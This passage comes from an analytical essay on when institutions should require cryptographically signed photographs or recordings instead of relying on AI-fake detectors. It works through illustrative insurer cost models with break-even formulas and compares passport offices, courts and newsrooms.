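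Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion. Google was measuring its own policy, but it handles the mail, so it is well placed to count. The companies sending the messages did the technical work, so recipients didn't have to do anything. Smaller senders, such as a club writing to its members, faced lighter requirements.

A scammer can comply with email authentication by registering a domain that looks like an insurer's and setting up the signatures correctly. A message from that domain asking for bank details will pass every check, as will one from a real account that a thief has taken over. The signature shows which domain sent the message, but the recipient still has to decide whether that domain belongs to the insurer. Email companies therefore still run spam and fraud detectors on authenticated mail.

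### Control over capture and ways around the rule

| Requirement | Who controls how the record is made | What an honest person can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| German passport photographs | The office or a registered photographer | Use the other route, or rely on the municipality's arrangements |
| Indian certificates | Whoever owns the device, often not the party in court | Bring the original, or ask the judge to order a certificate |
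| Passport chips in remote identity checks | The issuing country controls the document, and the customer controls the phone | Use another document or a trusted referee under NIST's guidelines |
| Photographs in an insurer's app | The insurer controls the app, and the claimant controls the phone | Depends on the insurer |
| Bulk email | The sending company | Small senders face a lighter requirement |

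Germany had the most control over how people made the record, and offices can correct most of its mistakes. A person whose photograph doesn't arrive can have another taken at a terminal, as long as the terminal works. Even so, the government had to let offices accept paper photographs for a period because its own equipment was late.

Indian courts had no control over the cameras and phones that produced their evidence, and they usually saw the recordings long after the event. An applicant whose passport photograph is refused loses a few euros and perhaps has to make a second appointment, but the candidate in Jalna could not have filmed the nomination office again.

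## When requiring authentication costs less than detecting fakes

An insurer can estimate when asking for signed photographs would be cheaper than relying on a detector. The figures here are illustrative, and an insurer would have to replace them with its own.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claim photographs, of which F = 200 are fake and G = 9,800 are genuine. Each fake it misses costs M = 5,000, mostly in the payout. A manual review costs R = 100, and we assume for now that it always gives the right answer. Refusing an honest claimant costs H = 1,000 in complaints, appeals and lost customers.

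Start with a detector whose detection rate, d, is 90% and whose false alarm rate, f, is 5%. It flags 180 fakes and 490 genuine photographs, so 27% of the 670 flagged items are fake. The reviews cost 67,000 and the 20 missed fakes cost 100,000, for a total of 167,000. If a new generator cuts the detection rate to 50%, the insurer misses 100 fakes and the total rises to 559,000. In general, detection costs

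R(dF + fG) + M(1 − d)F.

Now suppose the insurer asks for signatures, pays the signed claims and reviews the rest. Let u be the share of honest claimants who can't sign, and k the number of fakes that carry false signatures. If u is 30% and k is 10, staff review 2,940 genuine photographs and 190 fakes. The 3,130 reviews cost 313,000 and the ten signed fakes cost 50,000, or 363,000 in total. The formula is

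R(uG + F − k) + Mk.

(Far more than 30% of people lack a signing phone in December 2026, but an insurer with its own app might get down to that figure.)

An insurer that refused unsigned photographs outright would turn away 2,940 honest claimants and still pay the ten signed fakes, which would cost 2,990,000. Paying every claim without checking would cost 1,000,000.

### Two break-even points

With the other figures fixed, detection costs 1,049,000 − 980,000d, where d is the detection rate. The requirement with a fallback costs 363,000, so it costs less than detection when the detection rate is below 70%.

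The requirement costs 69,000 + 980,000u, where u is the share of honest claimants who lack a signing device. The 90% detector costs 167,000, so the requirement costs less than even this good detector when u is below 10%.

A review costs 100 and catching a fake saves 5,000, so a review is worth its cost if the photograph has more than a 2% chance of being fake. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, 19 of the 2,812 unsigned photographs it passes are fake, or 0.7%, and reviewing them all would waste money. If it catches 50%, 95 of the 2,888 it passes are fake, or 3.3%, and the reviews are worth it. At 70%, the share is exactly 2% and the reviews break even.

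For other figures, the requirement is cheaper when

(M − R)((1 − d)F − k) > RG(u − f).

The left side is what the insurer saves by catching more fakes, and the right side is what it spends reviewing more honest claimants. With the figures above, the inequality reduces to u < 1 − d, so the requirement costs less if the share of honest claimants who can't sign is smaller than the share of fakes the detector misses.

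The 5% false alarm rate may be too low. A 90% detector would be a worse choice than the requirement if it wrongly flagged more than 25% of genuine photographs. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports that the most usable detector in its test wrongly flagged 39.1% of real smartphone photographs, at a threshold set with modern fakes.

Running the detector only on unsigned photographs doesn't help in this example. With the 90% detector, it would spare the insurer 343 false alarms but let through nine more fakes, and the total would rise from 167,000 to 176,800.

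### Where suspicion falls

When 30% of honest claimants can't sign, fakes make up 190 of the 3,130 unsigned photographs, or 6%. When only 5% can't sign, there are just 490 honest unsigned photographs, so the same 190 fakes make up 28% of the unsigned total.

The insurer benefits because its reviews find more fakes and the total cost falls to 118,000. The driver with an old phone is as honest as before, but her photograph is now in a group where more than one in four is fake.

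Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate a similar effect for political recordings. They assume that 30% of recordings are fake, that nobody can forge a signature, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If nobody signs, an unsigned recording that passes the detector is 96% likely to be genuine. If people sign 90% of genuine recordings, that probability drops to 69%.

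Darapaneni and her colleagues welcome this as a "price on not signing" and expect campaigns to sign every recording they want people to believe. That expectation is reasonable for a campaign with a press office, but a tenant with a six-year-old phone can't respond to the incentive, so it only penalizes her.

Fakes are much rarer in the insurer's case, and a detector can remove most of the extra suspicion. Even when only 5% of honest claimants can't sign, an unsigned photograph that passes the 90% detector is about 96% likely to be genuine. An insurer that requires signed photographs could therefore use its detector to clear honest people quickly, as well as to catch fakes.

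### Reviews that make mistakes

So far we have assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people without forensic training genuine and AI-generated evidence photographs. On pictures of car damage, participants rejected 38.0% of the genuine photographs and missed 27.8% of the fakes. They also rejected about half of the genuine receipts and lists.

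If the insurer's reviewers did no better on car damage, detection with the 90% detector would cost about 603,000 and the requirement about 1.74 million, which is more than paying every claim unchecked. The requirement's cost rises more because the requirement sends six times as many honest people to a reviewer.

The participants had only the picture, which they couldn't enlarge, and half of the pictures were fake. But a claims handler can ask for another angle or send an engineer. Suppose such reviews wrongly refuse 2% of honest claimants and miss 10% of fakes. Detection then costs 266,800, and requiring authentication costs 516,800. The first break-even point moves from a detection rate of 70% to about 62%, and the second moves from 10% of honest claimants to about 9%.

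The success of a requirement therefore depends more on how the institution handles unsigned evidence than on the signatures themselves. If reviewers only inspect unsigned photographs more closely, they will refuse many honest people, and they may already be doing so. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports that an investigator at a claims firm is concerned about this mistake.

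### Fraudsters who adapt

If fraudsters switch to a generator whose fakes the detector misses more often, d falls. If they find a way to get false signatures, k rises, and each additional signed fake costs the insurer 4,900. With 30% of honest claimants unable to sign, the requirement no longer costs less than even the 50% detector once 50 of the 200 fakes carry signatures.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models people who choose which detail to fake after learning how often an institution checks each one. In the model, people stop faking a detail when the chance of getting caught times what they would lose is at least the gain left after paying for the fake.

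Suppose a driver would gain 5,000 from a false claim. If caught, he gets nothing and pays a 5,000 fine, which leaves him 10,000 worse off than if he had succeeded. An unsigned fake costs him almost nothing to make, so the insurer has to catch at least half of such fakes to deter him. If a false signature costs 4,000, he stands to gain only 1,000, and a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to deter him. But if somebody finds a flaw like the Nikon Z6 III's and sells false signatures for 50, the insurer again needs to catch about half.

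Signing thus raises the cost of lying, while detection raises the risk of being caught. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) draws the same distinction between an earlier economic model, in which lying is costly but undetectable, and its own, in which a detector gives imperfect evidence of a lie.

The insurer can also run its detector on signed photographs. When 5% of honest claimants can't sign and ten fakes carry signatures, this adds about 2,500 to the total cost. If the number of signed fakes doubles to 20, it saves about 42,000. For a small cost, the extra check protects against a flaw nobody has discovered yet, provided that the detector works as well on signed fakes as on others.

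A requirement may also discourage fraud, but this saves little. If the number of fakes fell from 200 to 100 and ten still carried signatures, the insurer's cost would fall only from 363,000 to 353,000. It would still have to review 2,940 honest claimants, because the fakes would return if it stopped reviewing them.

Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) similarly conclude in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* that an insurer should investigate some claims even when it expects the investigations to lose money, because the threat of investigation deters fraud. They therefore advise against running the investigation unit as a profit center. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that the best amount of checking is just enough to deter faking, because checks sometimes lead to false accusations.

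### Rare fakes and small claims

The costs change a lot with the number of fakes. The table keeps the total at 10,000 photographs, the share of honest claimants who can't sign at 30%, and the share of fakes with false signatures at 5%. It again assumes that reviews are always right.

| Fakes among 10,000 | Pay every claim | 90% detector | 50% detector | Requirement with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
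| 20 | 100,000 | 61,700 | 100,900 | 306,300 |
| 200 | 1,000,000 | 167,000 | 559,000 | 363,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 635,000 | 2,595,000 | 615,000 |

When fakes are very rare, the requirement costs three times as much as paying all the fakes, and the weak detector isn't worth using either. When one photograph in ten is fake, the requirement costs less than even the 90% detector. It becomes cheaper than that detector at a base rate of about 9%.

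The base rate also affects which detector to buy. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector with a combination of several. If 1% of images are fake, about 57% of the single detector's alerts are correct, compared with 13% of the combination's, because the combination raises more than nine times as many false alarms.

Few insurers know their base rate, so they should repeat the calculation for several plausible values, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for any measure of how often alerts are correct. The paper also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. An insurer could ask for signed photographs only on claims above a certain amount, which would also spare people with small claims the trouble.

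Real prices may be much less favorable to a requirement than the invented ones. In the theft and collision claims that Dionne and his colleagues studied from a large European car insurer, an investigation cost €280 and the average claim was €1,284. Leaving deterrence aside, an investigation therefore paid for itself only if the claim had at least a 22% chance of being fraudulent. With those two figures and 200 fakes in 10,000 claims, the requirement would cost about €889,000, while paying every fake would cost €257,000.

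Their solution was to score each claim on 13 warning signs of fraud and investigate only those above a threshold. About 8% of the insurer's claims were fraudulent. In the best version, investigators examined 9.23% of all claims, including 67% of the fraudulent ones and 4% of the honest ones. This saved 41% of what fraud would otherwise have cost.

The study assumed perfect investigations and used data from before AI-generated photographs, but it suggests that an insurer could also treat a missing signature as one warning sign among many. Under Dionne's model, a warning sign remains useful even when some fraudsters can hide it, as long as it is still more common in fraudulent claims than in honest ones. In the insurer's example, 95% of fakes and 30% of honest photographs lack a signature, so a missing signature is about three times as common among fakes. That makes it useful, but much weaker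 than a flag from the 90% detector, which is 18 times as common among fakes.

### Who pays for a wrong refusal

The insurer estimates H, the cost of refusing an honest claimant, from its own accounts. If it puts H below about 106, refusing all unsigned photographs becomes cheaper than reviewing them. The driver may have lost a 5,000 payout, but most of that loss is missing from the insurer's figures. An insurer whose customers rarely complain could therefore profit from a strict requirement that does much more harm than good.

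Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find the same conflict in their model. A company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsher penalties and fewer checks than someone concerned with everyone's welfare would. A regulator could narrow this gap by making insurers compensate people they wrongly refuse.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) examines whether platforms such as YouTube should rely on detection alone or also require creators to label AI-generated work. The platform earns more with the requirement only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheap to make. Creators as a group always earn less with the requirement. As AI content becomes very valuable, the platform's best penalty for failing to label it falls to zero.

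This seems to contradict Darapaneni and her colleagues, who expect signing to become more useful as fakes become more common. But a platform earns money from good AI videos, whereas an insurer gains nothing from a good fake. As with platforms, though, an institution can profit from a rule while the people who have to comply with it lose.

### Why a court can't use the same prices

If a criminal court received the same mix of recordings as the insurer and excluded all the unsigned ones, it would lose 2,940 genuine recordings to keep out 190 fakes, or about 15 for each fake. That would make sense only if admitting a fake were at least 15 times as harmful as excluding a genuine recording. If only 5% of honest people were unable to sign, the court would lose between two and three genuine recordings for each fake.

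But no single ratio can be right for every recording. One of the 2,940 might be a friend's phone video showing the defendant in another city at the time of the crime. Excluding it could lead to an innocent man's conviction, and so could admitting a fake from the prosecution. Another might show a street that nine other cameras also filmed, and excluding it would probably matter little.

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim can pay it later with interest. It can also accept some mistakes because it saves money on thousands of other claims. A court can't give a wrongly convicted prisoner back five years, and its savings on other trials don't compensate him. The court also doesn't bear the loss itself and may never learn that it made a mistake. It can still use the calculation to see how many genuine recordings a rule would exclude, but it has to weigh each recording's importance to the case.

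### When to switch

The inequality favors a requirement when an institution controls how people make the records. If it supplies the camera or the app, more honest people can comply and fewer fraudsters can get false signatures, so both u and k fall. If people have to use their own phones, u depends on how many of those phones can sign records.

A high cost per missed fake also favors switching. If 30% of honest claimants can't sign, the requirement costs less than the 90% detector only when M is above 24,600. If only 10% can't sign, an M of 5,000 is enough.

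The fallback has to be cheap and accurate, and the institution needs enough staff to run it. If the insurer could review only 1,000 of its 10,000 photographs, it would have to wait to require signed photographs until only about 8% of honest claimants lacked signing devices. Otherwise, claimants would have to queue for review, and some might give up.

The model leaves out the cost of setting up the system, which repeated transactions help to repay. If an app costs 500,000 and u falls to 5%, the requirement saves 49,000 per 10,000 photographs compared with the 90% detector, so the insurer would recover the cost of the app after about 102,000 photographs.

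A continuing relationship also gives an institution other ways to respond to suspicion. *Insurance Claims Fraud* (Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner, 2021) describes car insurers that raise the next year's premium after any claim instead of paying for an audit. This is simple, but honest claimants pay the higher premium too.

### Four institutions

An insurer should switch to requiring authenticated evidence when the claim is large and the damage is still there to photograph. It can ask for pictures through its own app and send an engineer to anyone who can't use it. For small claims, and for dashcam footage of the accident itself, it should keep using a detector and checking for other warning signs. If the claim rests on a photographed repair bill, the handler would do better to ring the garage.

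A passport office has the strongest case for requiring authentication. It can take the photograph itself, which brings u close to zero for people who can reach an office. A missed morph, meanwhile, may remain usable for ten years. If a photograph fails, the office can take another. The main costs are equipment and travel, as Germany found, and they fall most heavily on people who live far from an office.

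Where an office can't control how photographs are taken, Ngan and Grother suggest setting the detector's threshold so that staff can investigate every photograph it flags each day. They also describe how control in one place can reduce the need for detection elsewhere. A border gate could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take applicants' photographs in person, which would spare those travelers false alarms.

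In most cases, a criminal court meets only one of the conditions, which is that a missed fake does serious harm. The court can't choose a bystander's phone, most witnesses appear only once, few phones can sign what they record, and the fallback of questioning people and examining devices is slow. It shouldn't require signatures from everyone, but it can expect them from police forces, which meet more of the conditions because they choose their own cameras and use them every day.

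A newsroom can require signed originals from its own photographers and the agencies it pays, because it works with them repeatedly and can lend them cameras. For strangers' videos, u is close to 100%, partly because, as Darapaneni and colleagues note, WhatsApp removes metadata by default. A requirement would send nearly every such clip to a reviewer, but a careful newsroom already reviews clips before publishing them. It may receive hundreds of clips but publish only a few, so it can spend hours on each of those. It can also delay publication, though it may lose the story to a less careful competitor.
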